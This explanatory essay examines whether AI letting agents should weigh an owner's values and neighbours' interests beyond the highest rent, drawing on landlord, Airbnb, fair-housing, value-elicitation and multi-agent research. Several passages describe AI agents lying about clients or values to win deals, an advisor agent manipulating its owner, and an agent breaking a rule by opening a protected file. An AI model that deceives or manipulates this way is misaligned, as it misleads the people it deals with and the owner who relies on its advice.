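Private landlords in Germany raise rents less often than companies do, as we would expect if landlords' personal regard for tenants they know affects the rent. In one study, about 22% of tenants had a rent increase in a given year, and the chance was 7 to 8.5 percentage points higher with a firm or cooperative than with a private individual. Private landlords also charged less than the market rent from the start of a tenancy. The low starting rent can't be a reward for reliability, because the landlord hadn't yet seen the tenant pay. It may be generosity, but a low rent also attracts more applicants and lets the landlord choose among them.

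American investors who buy houses to rent out behave more like the German firms. Lee and Wylie (2024), in *Institutional Investors, Rents, and Neighborhood Change in the Single Family Residential Market*, found that these investors raise rents 60% faster than average when they first buy a house. If the average increase were 5%, theirs would be 8%.

The difference is larger for evictions. *The Social and Institutional Contexts Underlying Landlords' Eviction Practices* (2021) draws on 15 years of court and property records from Boston. Large landlords filed for eviction at two to three times the rate of small ones, over smaller debts, and tenant characteristics did not explain the difference. Its author, Gomory, argues that small landlords find eviction morally difficult because they know the tenant, while large landlords treat it as routine. According to Planetizen's *How Ownership Structure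 Impacts Eviction Rates*, buildings had similar filing rates before they were sold, but a building's rate quadrupled in the year a large owner bought it.

Comparing the same building under different owners gives good evidence that impersonal management changes what happens to tenants. It is less clear that the tenants lose their homes. A large landlord's eviction filing had 68% lower odds of ending in removal, so many filings were probably a way of collecting rent. Landlords in general are also often patient about late rent. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a sample of tenants in the upper Midwest in which half missed rent at some point, and landlords usually waited for two or three months of arrears before filing.

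Two other studies suggest that the contrast between kind individuals and ruthless companies is too simple:

- In New York, *The rise of corporate landlords* found that companies charged more and filed more evictions, but that the differences shrank considerably after allowing for the building. Mura-Kröger (2026), in *Corporate Ownership of NYC Multi-Unit Properties Associated with More Frequent Evictions*, puts them at 3% on asking rents and 2.1 filings per 100 homes.
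- In Ireland, *Landlord size, rent controls and rent pricing behaviour* (2025) found that landlords with more than 100 properties were twice as likely as smaller ones to charge the legal maximum in rent-controlled areas, but much less likely to impose a large increase.

The New York companies also housed six more tenants per 1,000 homes who paid with housing vouchers, a government subsidy for people on low incomes. So they were harder on tenants who fell behind, but more open to applicants other landlords might have avoided.

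Small landlords' methods of choosing tenants may help explain this. Decker's *How Landlords of Small Rental Properties Decide Who Gets Housed* describes owners who like to meet applicants in person. These owners were less likely to report a missed payment, so the method seems to work. But a meeting also reveals an applicant's race, national origin and whether she has children, all of which the owner has to ignore, even if the last tenant with the same background damaged the property. The American Sociological Association's *Study Explores the Role of Landlords in Housing Discrimination* (2021) describes interviews with 157 landlords in four US cities, in which small landlords spoke of "gut feelings" about applicants' appearance, demeanour and family.

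### Taking less money for a house

House sellers sometimes turn down the highest offer because a lower one is more certain. Refusing the highest offer is therefore not always evidence of scruples, though it seems better evidence than a landlord's failure to get round to raising the rent. The journalist Stuart Thompson chose a lower offer on a chatbot's advice when he sold his home in upstate New York, as he describes in a New York Times article that The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted. He uploaded his three offers, all well above the asking price, to Google's Gemini, which recommended the most certain one, although it was slightly lower than the highest. Thompson and his wife agreed, and sold for about $605,000.

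Even a seller who cares only about money can have reason to take a lower offer if it is more certain to go through. Suppose a rival had offered Thompson $610,000 and, if that sale collapsed, the next buyer would have paid $560,000. He should then refuse the higher offer if its chance of collapsing is above 10%. By his account, the offers differed mostly in price, conditions and deposit, and who the buyers were doesn't seem to have come up.

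Robert Levine, the Florida seller mentioned earlier, got bolder advice. *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT assured him he was right to list the house for $100,000 more than estate agents had advised. One chatbot backed a high price and the other a slightly lower one, but both were helping a seller get the most money he could safely expect. The two cases show that a chatbot can consider more than the highest figure, but they are no evidence that it will consider anything besides money.

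### Invented guests on Airbnb

The clearest evidence that owners give up money for other reasons is about race. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Benjamin Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent about 6,400 messages in July 2015 to Airbnb hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington. They used 20 guest accounts without photos, identical except for names that Americans associate with either white or Black people. Each host received one message, asking about a weekend about eight weeks away.

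In one experiment, hosts accepted about 50% of guests with white-sounding names and 42% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap persisted whether the host was Black or white, rented out a room or a whole home, and had one property or several. It disappeared among hosts who had recently had a Black guest, so a subset of hosts probably accounts for most of it. Names can also suggest social class, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of class and race.

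The researchers then checked which homes stayed empty that weekend and estimated that a host who rejected a Black guest lost $65 to $100 in revenue on average. These hosts considered who was asking and gave up money because of it, as we hope owners will in the rental example, while an agent told only to maximise revenue would have taken the booking.

Airbnb has since changed what hosts see and decide:

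| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Since 2018, hosts see a guest's photo only after accepting | Closed about a fifth of the gap in booking success between Black and white guests |
| From January 2022, hosts in Oregon see only initials until they accept | National figures do not isolate the effect |
| From November 2022, more guests qualify for Instant Book, which needs no approval from the host | The gap fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, alongside other changes |

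The first result comes from Airbnb's own analysis of its US bookings. ClickOnDetroit's *Airbnb will change process to fight discrimination in Oregon* (2022) describes the Oregon rule, which followed a lawsuit claiming that hosts could infer race from first names. The 2023 figures are from Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), which credits wider use of Instant Book and reminders for hosts to answer requests.

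In 2021, 91.4% of Black guests' attempts to book succeeded, compared with 94.1% of white guests'. That gap is much smaller than the experiment's, but most reservations went through Instant Book, where the host doesn't choose the guest. If Instant Book had no racial gap and both groups used it equally, the gap among requests that hosts decided on would have been more than 5 percentage points. The improvement by 2023 was modest in relative terms. A Black guest's attempt was 46% more likely to fail than a white guest's in 2021 and 37% more likely in 2023.

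Giving hosts more information about guests, rather than less, can also reduce racial discrimination. WashU's *How new Airbnb nondiscrimination policy may be worse* describes experiments in which invented guests had a review from a previous host. Even when the review was negative, hosts accepted 58.2% of guests with white-sounding names and 57.4% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps hosts rely on race when they lack better information about a guest.

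### Love letters to sellers

Home buyers in the United States sometimes write to the seller about themselves and why they want the house. Estate agents call these messages love letters. Some sellers say that a letter persuaded them to accept a young family's offer over a higher one from an investor. Critics of price-maximising agents want to protect choices similar to this one.

A buyer's letter to a seller about her family almost always reveals what kind of family it is. The National Association of Realtors, the main American estate agents' body, has warned that a buyer who writes of picturing her children running downstairs on Christmas morning has disclosed both her religion and the fact that she has children. A seller who chooses her for either reason may be breaking the law, even if he simply feels that she is like him.

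In 2021 Oregon became the first state to require sellers' agents to reject anything from a buyer other than the usual documents. A federal judge, Marco Hernández, blocked the law in March 2022, less than three months after it took effect. He accepted that the state had good reason to prevent discrimination, but found that the law probably violated the right to free speech because it covered much more than discriminatory messages. An agent couldn't have passed on a letter that only praised the garden. The state later agreed not to enforce the law.

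The ban also applied only to agents. A seller like Thompson, who had none, could have read every letter.

### The case for impersonal exchange

There is an old argument that outsiders are safer when sellers know nothing about them. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman observed that someone buying bread can't tell the politics or race of the farmer who grew the wheat, so the farmer's living doesn't depend on the buyer's opinion of him. Gary Becker had argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that prejudice costs the prejudiced person money, which gives unprejudiced competitors an advantage.

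Some evidence suggests that online markets can reduce racial discrimination. Benjamin Edelman and colleagues cite one study that found Black customers paid more than white customers at car dealerships, and another that found no such difference when people bought cars online. They add that sellers on Amazon, eBay and Expedia in effect agree in advance to accept every buyer. Automation can also help sellers, as Airbnb's Smart Pricing did for the Black hosts who used it.

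On this view, a rental agent that takes the highest bid does something valuable by ignoring who the bidder is, because a Black family with the best offer gets the flat.

The argument is strong where identity has no financial relevance to the seller, but much weaker where it helps predict who will pay, because an agent with no prejudice may then discriminate for profit. *A Home for Digital Equity* argues that automated tenant screening discriminates indirectly, by relying on credit scores, eviction records and criminal histories that reflect past segregation. Impersonal management does not guarantee equal treatment after tenants move in, either. The American Prospect reported research in which corporate landlords filed evictions against Black tenants at about three times the expected rate, a disparity almost twice that of individual landlords.

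A price-maximiser may also act on other people's prejudice if they pay. In the auction theory discussed earlier, an owner could charge twenty neighbours €20 each to keep out noisy visitors, and could do the same if the neighbours wanted to keep out a Black family. A purely financial agent also protects only outsiders who can pay. Landlords interviewed in the study described by the American Sociological Association overcame their stereotypes of voucher holders when letting to them was profitable, which suggests that impersonal exchange helps poor tenants most when somebody subsidises their rent.

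### Admitting some considerations and barring others

An owner's agent could see the number of guests, the length of stay and any past complaints about noise, without seeing names, photos or personal letters. The experiments with reviews support this approach, because they suggest that relevant information can reduce the influence of prejudice.

Information that seems neutral can correlate with race. Some Airbnb hosts limited Instant Book to guests whose previous hosts had all recommended them. Airbnb found that Black and Latino guests had fewer reviews than white and Asian guests, and it has since widened its definition of a good record. An agent that interviews applicants faces the same problem with language, because a message still shows the writer's dialect after the name is removed. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes voice as one of the main ways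 housing discrimination works, and notes that landlords already use language models to screen tenants' messages.

We also can't assume that a model's biases match its owner's. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 steered home seekers towards different areas depending on their race. But Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on job applications and found only one that favoured white-sounding names. The other models with a significant gap favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. These hiring results may not hold for letting, but a gap in either direction would be a reason to withhold names from the model.

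Software is easier to check than people because researchers can test it many more times. Investigators of housing discrimination traditionally send pairs of similar buyers of different races to the same estate agent and compare how they are treated. A host who is tested with invented guests will notice by the third or fourth, but Gao and colleagues could give every model 24,024 paired job postings.

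### What fair housing law forbids an agent to weigh

The US Fair Housing Act bars owners from refusing to let or sell a home, or offering worse terms, because of race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability or familial status (having children under 18). The same limits apply when owners use software. The Act does not list wealth, so owners may generally take the highest bid or turn it down for a reason the Act doesn't cover.

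Several of the examples in the original podcast conversation come close to the line:

| What worries the owner | A rule that the Act forbids | A rule about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| An absent oligarch | No Russians | The tenant must live there most of the year |
| Rowdy fraternity boys | No groups of men | No parties, and a deposit against noise |
| Losing long-term residents | Only people of the same religion as the neighbours | A lease of at least a year |

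Rules about conduct can still carry legal risk. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that a neutral rule can break the Fair Housing Act if it falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. A limit of six people is risky because it would shut out a couple with five children, and a preference for locals is risky in a town where nearly all the locals are white. A presidential order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

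The Act doesn't ban discrimination by age or marital status, although some states do. It also exempts some small landlords, such as owners who live in a building with no more than four homes, unless they advertise a discriminatory preference. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 bars racial discrimination in letting property and has no such exemption. Benjamin Edelman and colleagues noted in 2017 that most legal scholars thought anti-discrimination laws probably didn't apply to many of Airbnb's smaller hosts. An agent designed for all landlords would do better to follow the strictest rules than to work out which owners are exempt.

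### What people say they would delegate

Surveys reveal little about whether owners want their agents to consider more than price, because most of their questions are about how much people trust AI. As noted earlier, shoppers trust AI less at the checkout. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, around seven in ten Americans thought AI should have at least some role in forecasting the weather and in detecting financial crime. About two thirds wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Choosing a tenant is between these, since it involves both money and a judgement about a person.

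Experiments suggest that people might be reluctant to let AI choose for them even if the software improves. The law professors Bartholomew and Becher describe one in which people booking a trip deliberately picked options that didn't match their stated preferences after learning that their choices were predictable. In others, people resisted help from AI more when they felt it was taking the choice away from them. Bartholomew and Becher think people value shopping partly as a way to exercise ethical judgement.

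If owners feel the same about letting, many may want neither an agent that ignores their values nor one that acts on them. They might prefer an agent that collects the bids, explains what each would mean for the neighbours, and leaves the choice to them. The owner's scruples would then still influence the decision, as would any prejudices she has.

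## Proposals for agents that act on their owner's values

Edelman's letting agent would neither take the top bid automatically nor leave every decision to the owner. It would make the easy choices itself, based on what it had learned about her, and return the hard ones. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described roughly this procedure:

1. The agent interviews the owner about past lets. It asks which felt meaningful or right, which were hard, and what made them hard.
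2. It follows up on her answers. If she enjoyed letting to an older couple who loved the place, it asks how she could tell beforehand that they would.
3. It writes down what she pays attention to, in a form she can read.
4. It questions applicants about the same things. Soon it would be questioning the applicants' own agents, which could answer far more questions than anyone would bother with by email.
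5. It sorts applicants into a definite yes, a definite no and a hard choice.
6. It either makes the hard choice and checks it with her afterwards, or hands it back to her. Her answer goes into its notes.

The last step is there because owners can't foresee everything. Edelman imagined an owner who bans bachelorette parties and whose agent then turns away some young people she would have wanted to give a chance. He wants the agent to act on the view she would take if she had all the information.

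The procedure doesn't specify how to weigh any of this against price. The agent's notes might record that the owner cares about long-term residents, but not how much rent she would give up for them. The agent could learn this from how she decides the hard choices. If she picks the family when it bids €300 a month less than the visitors, but picks the visitors when the gap is €400, the most she would give up is between those two amounts. An owner of a holiday home might make dozens of such decisions a year, but one who lets a flat on yearly leases would make very few, so her agent would learn slowly.

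### Applicants' agents that lie

Rutt objected that an applicant's agent would lie to get its client accepted. Edelman replied that this depends on whether one side can gain only at the other's expense. He agreed that lying is a big problem in those cases, and suggested authentication, vetting and outside information. But he was more interested in deals that benefit both sides, like his discount for the permaculture group at the event space. Other groups could fake a history of workshops on their websites, but he thought things would often work out anyway.

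Rutt then imagined an association of retired Monsanto salesmen whose agent invents whatever history it needs. Edelman accepted that reputation systems and networks of vouching would be necessary. He said many people were already working on them, so his group could concentrate on problems others neglect.

Dividing up the research this way is sensible, but it doesn't help an owner who has to choose a tenant now. The discount that makes the permaculture deal attractive to both sides also rewards anyone who can pass for a permaculture group. If the discount is €500 and a fake history costs €50 to produce, lying is profitable if it works more than one time in ten. AI makes fake websites cheaper, although ten years of reviews by real participants would still be hard to fake.

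Owners are better protected against lies that are discovered later. If a stag party poses as a quiet family, the neighbours will hear it and the owner can keep the deposit, but she may never discover that a tenant only pretended to care about farming. A letting agent would therefore do better to rely on conduct that somebody can check than on applicants' stated beliefs.

Edelman and colleagues want agents to find agreements that benefit everyone, which they call win-win negotiation. Software can sometimes prove its intentions by revealing its exact goals or source code, but this works only for narrow kinds of program. They suggest that agents commit to values instead, because a value covers situations that nobody thought to list. For example, if a tenant's agent committed its client to being a good neighbour, that commitment would cover late parties, overflowing bins and leaking pipes without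 a clause for each. Edelman and colleagues do not yet have a method for stopping agents from lying about their values, and they treat this as an open problem.

Edelman also told Rutt about plans for a "super negotiator" that would interview everyone involved in a deal and look for better terms. He thinks people usually consider too few possibilities. For example, a company hires someone for a vacant job without asking whether their skills would be more useful elsewhere in the company. Similarly, the owner may never have thought to ask for a three-year lease, which a family that can't match the visitors' €1,800 might offer to sign.

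### What rankings and written instructions leave out

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* sets out a programme that aims to align every layer of society with what people value, from individuals and their software up to companies, markets and governments. It describes how information gets lost between these layers. For example, a recommender system records a person's wish for companionship as clicks, and the firm that runs the system records it as part of a count of daily users.

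Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on the two usual ways of telling a machine what people want. They argue that one of these, a ranking of preferences often inferred from past choices, mixes up people's values with habit, social pressure and addiction. An owner who took the top bid for three years because she was behind on her mortgage looks the same in the records as one who didn't care who lived in her flat. The market experiments discussed earlier add to this worry, since many people showed less concern for others when trading than when deciding alone.

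A ranking also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose two owners would each give up €350 a month to have residents instead of visitors, one because she wants quiet and the other because she wants neighbours who get to know each other. A novelist asks to rent for three months. He would suit the first owner well but be little better than a tourist to the second, and an agent that knows only the €350 figure can't tell whether its owner would want him. Edelman and colleagues accept that a ranking could in theory cover every combination of circumstances, but it would be impractically large.

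They add that nobody can ask about every possible pair of options, so whoever writes the questions already needs some idea of what values are like. For example, you might ask whether somebody would keep a promise under pressure to learn whether they value integrity, but you would choose that question only if you already had a concept of integrity.

The other usual method is to write instructions in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. In the paper's example, an AI has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas instead, and "helpful" doesn't settle which is best. If the developers later add "but be safe", they can't predict how this will affect other cases. People also tend to write slogans such as "family values", which in an owner's instructions might mean a preference for children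 in the building, or for married couples, or nothing much.

### What a thick model adds

A thick model of value commits its designers to a view of what a value or norm is, and so rules some things out. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which restricts how people can put words together but not what they say. They group the possible restrictions under four headings, which might apply to the flat like this:

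| Restriction | What it would mean for the owner |
|---|---|
| A value is part of living well, not only a means to something else | "Neighbours who know each other" counts, but "lower cleaning bills" does not |
| It has a basis in real choices or practices | She once turned down a higher bid for this reason |
| It holds up from several points of view, or helps people cooperate | Tenants and other owners can see the point of it too |
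| A new version has to improve on the old one | After a tenant who was never there, "people who stay" becomes "people who take part" |

The paper describes two further kinds of agent that would use such models. A value-stewardship agent acts on a person's lasting values and helps her think them through. If she asks for help with her health, it finds out whether she mostly wants to enjoy being active before it tries to improve her blood test results. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, which includes the institute's team, describes this job as being both a "faithful trustee" and a "skilled advisor".

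An agent that acts as an advisor could manipulate its owner. A letting company's agent, for example, could lead an owner to believe that she values meeting travellers from all over the world because this earns the company more in fees. Edelman suggested that an agent could avoid manipulation by pointing out cases that a person hadn't considered, as when somebody who prizes honesty realises that it can be tactless. But an agent can still influence the owner through the cases it picks. The paper lists how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an unsolved research question.

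A normatively competent agent understands a community's unwritten rules and what they are for. An AI moderator without this understanding may enforce a ban on slurs by punishing members of a minority for using a word they have reclaimed. A normatively competent agent matters most to the neighbours, because it can take their interests into account even if its owner cares little about them.

Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Researchers have tested several of the parts separately, but none of these tests involved renting out a flat.

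### Interviewing people about what they value

The method closest to the letting agent's interview is moral graph elicitation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed it for deciding how a chatbot should behave, and describe it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, when she sees attending to them as part of living well. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value.

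In this process, GPT-4 interviews each participant and writes a "values card" that lists what the person attends to. It then writes short stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's. Other participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser. If most say yes, the process links the two values in a "moral graph". An algorithm Google developed for ranking web pages then identifies the highest-ranked values, giving extra credit to a value that people judge wiser than another highly rated one.

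Klingefjord and colleagues tested a method for collecting people's values with 500 participants, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions for a chatbot to answer, such as what to tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

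This is encouraging for the first three steps of Edelman's procedure, because most people can evidently complete such an interview and recognise themselves in the result. But we don't know whether the cards predict what people would choose, since even a horoscope can seem accurate to the person reading it. A letting agent would need to pass a test like the one in Anthropic's book swap, where agents were only modestly better than guessing at predicting which books their users would prefer.

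The trial also tested whether values would carry over to new situations. Participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and picked the ones that seemed wise for their question. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. But the software had already selected cards that resembled the participant's own value, which made a good fit more likely. The result could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice on abortion from advice on homework, in which case they would be little use for choosing between two tenants.

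Rutt asked how a grammar for values can avoid building in its designers' own values. Edelman suggested checking that it can express known values and norms, such as different styles of honesty, and that it can't express things that are neither, such as "purple flamingos".

This would catch a grammar that is obviously too narrow, but not one that subtly changes what people mean. In the paper's table of example values, the rule "follow the word of the religious leader" appears beside the question of whether the chatbot can help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Someone who believes in obeying God's law may not accept an experienced mentor as a substitute. The interviewer steers people away from rules by asking what good thing a rule is meant to enable, which assumes that following the rule is not good in itself.

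It is somewhat reassuring that participants in the trial whose first answers were highly ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. But all the participants were American, and GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of values looked like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could have influenced the results, and that the method might work less well in very different cultures.

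### Learning a street's rules by watching

Neighbours' expectations could reach the agent without an interview. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software that learns norms from behaviour. It estimates what others want and then looks for moments when they hold back from getting it. If a driver in a hurry stops at an empty junction, there is probably a rule about stopping. The software updates its belief in each possible norm using Bayes' rule:

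P(norm | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | norm) × P(norm)

The left side is the probability that the norm exists, given what the software has observed. It rises when people behave in ways that are more likely if the norm exists than if it doesn't.

The agent then subtracts from its payoff the cost of breaking each norm, multiplied by the probability that the norm is real. Suppose the owner's agent sets the cost of breaking a local norm against party lets at €500 a month. If it assigns a 70% probability to the norm being real, it values the visitors' €1,800 at €1,450 and picks the family at €1,500. If it assigns 50%, it values the visitors' offer at €1,550 and picks them. The choice therefore depends heavily on how well the agent can tell real norms from imaginary ones.

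In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, a newcomer did not learn norms very accurately by watching other agents. The agents picked apples beside a river that gradually became polluted. The newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. When five were in force, it identified 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the norms it inferred were real, or about four real norms and nine false ones. The method was still much faster than others that need millions of steps.

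Some of the false norms merely overlapped with real ones, but others came from coincidence. The others kept the river clean, so the newcomer had never seen anybody move when it was more than 55% polluted, and decided that doing so was forbidden. Similarly, an agent might notice that nobody on a street lets to tourists and infer a norm against it, when the real reason is that tourists don't want to stay there.

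The newcomer also mostly missed one real norm, that farmers had to pay the cleaners in apples. Payment often failed because the farmer had to chase a moving cleaner, so the newcomer concluded that the norm probably didn't exist.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then replaced agents over time, so that each generation had to learn from the last. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations such as cleaning the river disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because agents had fewer chances to see anyone fulfil them. Software in a real neighbourhood might similarly be quick to learn that people don't hold parties on weeknights, but never pick up the custom of checking on an elderly neighbour.

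When the norms were in force, agents collected more apples in total and the orchards stayed healthy. But a group that started without norms settled on many that served no purpose. Real streets may have harmful norms, and software that learns from what people do could learn an unspoken rule against Black tenants as easily as a rule about noise. Somebody therefore has to decide which norms the software may follow.

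### Agreements that people would accept

Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that the right rules are the ones everybody affected would agree to under fair conditions. An agent could apply this to the street, but consulting everyone about every let would be slow. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that AI should use shortcuts, following established rules in ordinary cases and simulating a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. One way to choose between possible agreements is to work out how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, multiply the gains together, and pick the agreement with the largest product.

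The owner whose regard for residents is worth only €200 a month lets to the visitors if there is no agreement. Letting to the family would cost her €100 and save the twenty neighbouring households €400 in total, leaving €300 for the 21 parties to share. The bidders are not among these parties because each is offering all that the flat is worth to them and so has nothing to gain. The product of the parties' gains is largest when they gain equally, by about €14.29 each. Each household therefore pays the owner about €5.71 a month, and the family gets the flat.

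Contractualist reasoning can help neighbours whom the owner doesn't care much about, since an agent that followed her own values would have picked the visitors. But somebody has to collect the money agreed in the negotiation. If the agent only imagines the negotiation and then picks the family, the owner loses €100 a month under a deal she never agreed to.

The result also depends on what happens without an agreement. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the owner would have to pay them to accept the visitors. She would gain only €100 from the visitors and the neighbours would lose €400, so she would let the flat to the family instead, and the neighbours would pay nothing.

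Levine and colleagues tested simulated negotiation on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. The agent should follow the usual rule in the easy half, but in the hard half everyone would benefit if it broke the rule, for example by opening a protected file when the colleague who owned it was out of reach. Models told to follow rules were quick and nearly perfect on the easy cases but did badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods wrote little on the easy cases and usually simulated a negotiation on the hard ones.

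Levine and colleagues themselves decided which answers were right, on contractualist grounds, so a prompt to reason like a contractualist had an advantage. The test is better evidence that models can reason this way than that such reasoning leads to good decisions.

An agent working for one side may also overestimate how readily the neighbours would agree. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., and a New Year's Eve party to which all the neighbours have been invited and have consented. An exception makes sense there. An owner's agent might conclude that the neighbours wouldn't mind one stag party, and nobody would correct it. It would be safer to ask the neighbours when there are only twenty households and all can be reached by text message.

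### Owners with bad values

A faithful agent is no improvement if its owner wants to exclude people because of their race. Thick models don't solve this, because they provide a grammar for values and deliberately leave open what those values are. The interview might even hide the problem, since an owner who says she looks for "people who will appreciate the building" could be describing manners, money or skin colour, and may not know which herself.

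Levine and colleagues argue that agents should be only "reasonably steerable", meaning that no owner should be able to make her agent severely or permanently harm others, or stop other people's agents from achieving their goals. The ban on severe harm is useful, but the second limit is too broad for renting out homes, because a landlord who picks one tenant stops every other applicant's agent from achieving its goal. An agent would need to distinguish unfair refusals from fair ones, and fair housing law covers only some of the unfair ones.

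Most of the neighbours' losses in this example, at twenty euros a month per household, are also too small to trigger any safeguard against serious harm. An owner who cares only about money could therefore use a value-aware agent and still get the highest bid every time. The amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe would then favour her over owners who accept lower rent.

### "What if everybody does this?"

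An agent can also ask what would happen if everyone did what its owner is about to do. This might help on a street where each additional property let to visitors does more damage than the last. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource, and tested a prompt based on this question.

In the fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Each model can therefore take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons.

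Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the experiment with three runs for each set-up. These are the average numbers of months that the fishery lasted, out of a maximum of 12:

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
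| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

Without the prompt, each copy of GPT-4o-mini caught 20 tons in the first month, and together they emptied the lake. With the prompt, they caught 120 tons each over the year. GPT-4o did not exhaust the fish without the prompt but caught too little, about 71 tons per copy. The prompt raised this to 116.

Besides raising a moral question, however, the prompt told the models how much everybody could take before the stock would shrink. A model that couldn't work this out could copy the number, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking "what if everybody does this?" would have been enough. No one can give a letting agent such a reliable figure for how many tourist flats a street can support.

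Asking what would happen if everybody did the same can also lead an agent to the wrong decision. On the earlier example street, the first two lets to visitors earn their owners €300 a month more in total than they cost the neighbours. If all ten owners let to visitors, the neighbours lose far more than the owners gain. An agent that asked this question would therefore turn down all visitors, and the €300 gain would be lost. It would do better to ask about a more specific rule, such as "let to visitors only if fewer than two neighbours already do".

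Curvo and colleagues also mixed careful models with careless ones. When one copy of GPT-4o-mini joined four of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished at first, but the others persuaded it to cut back and the fish stock lasted all year. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini and three of DeepSeek-V3, the stock lasted the year in only one run out of three. With four copies of GPT-4o-mini, it collapsed almost immediately. If owners on a street behaved the same way, a few with careful agents could win over one careless owner but not a majority. In practice it would probably be harder, because a fisherman who empties the lake loses his own income, whereas an owner who lives elsewhere isn't disturbed by parties at the property.

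Later work has started to make the simulation more realistic. GovSim gives all agents the same role and rights, so *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies shared resources when some agents have more power than others. This is closer to a street where one company owns fifty flats. The paper also mentions research by Willis and others in 2025, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences looked after a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. In August, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still used GovSim's fishery, but connected some of the agents in chains, stars and trees. It used models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

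### Whether a good prompt would do as well

Both sets of tests suggest that better models need less help. Larger models sustained the lake without being told how, and in Levine and colleagues' experiment the smallest model gained the most from guidance. So a sceptic might say an owner should simply write a careful paragraph about what she wants and give it to a good model.

Klingefjord and colleagues accept that leaving the details to a model's understanding "could work", but object that nobody could inspect the values the model was using. They also object that it might apply average values, or values biased by its training data, instead of the best ones.

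These are good objections to a chatbot that serves millions of people guided by a few vague principles. They are weaker when one owner instructs one agent, because she can read the paragraph she wrote as easily as a values card and correct it when the agent makes a mistake. The card is also text, and the methods Levine and colleagues tested were prompts. Edelman told Rutt that he has nothing against using text. He thinks a theory of values is useful because people can use it to work out how much they need to say.

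The sceptic's case is also incomplete. The fishing models could work out a sustainable catch from the rules of the game, but no model can deduce why a particular owner wants residents in her flat, so somebody has to ask her. The most valuable parts of Edelman's design may therefore be the interview and the decisions returned to the owner, whether or not the notes have any special structure.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could interview a few hundred owners and give one agent the resulting values cards, another the raw transcripts, and a third a paragraph that each owner had written without being interviewed. The agents and the owners would then choose between the same pairs of applicants, without the owners seeing the agents' answers. If the cards and transcripts did equally well and both beat the paragraph, the benefit would come from the interview. If the cards did best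 on unfamiliar kinds of applicant, such as the novelist who wants the flat for three months, the result would be good evidence for thick models.

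## Proposals that change the market around the agents

If an owner cares only about rent, even a value-aware agent that represents her values perfectly would let her flat to the visitors for €1,800. The family gets the flat only if somebody makes letting to them the better deal for her, or forbids letting to the visitors. Some people want the neighbours' agents to bargain with her. Others would pay sellers by results, or allow her agent to seek the highest price within limits that a city sets.

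### Paying the owner to choose the family

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts over harm through private deals, provided that bargaining was cheap and everyone knew who had the right to do what. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI agents could make bargaining cheap enough for this to work widely. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma puts a high price on diesel fumes, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether it is cheaper to pay the street's residents or take another route.

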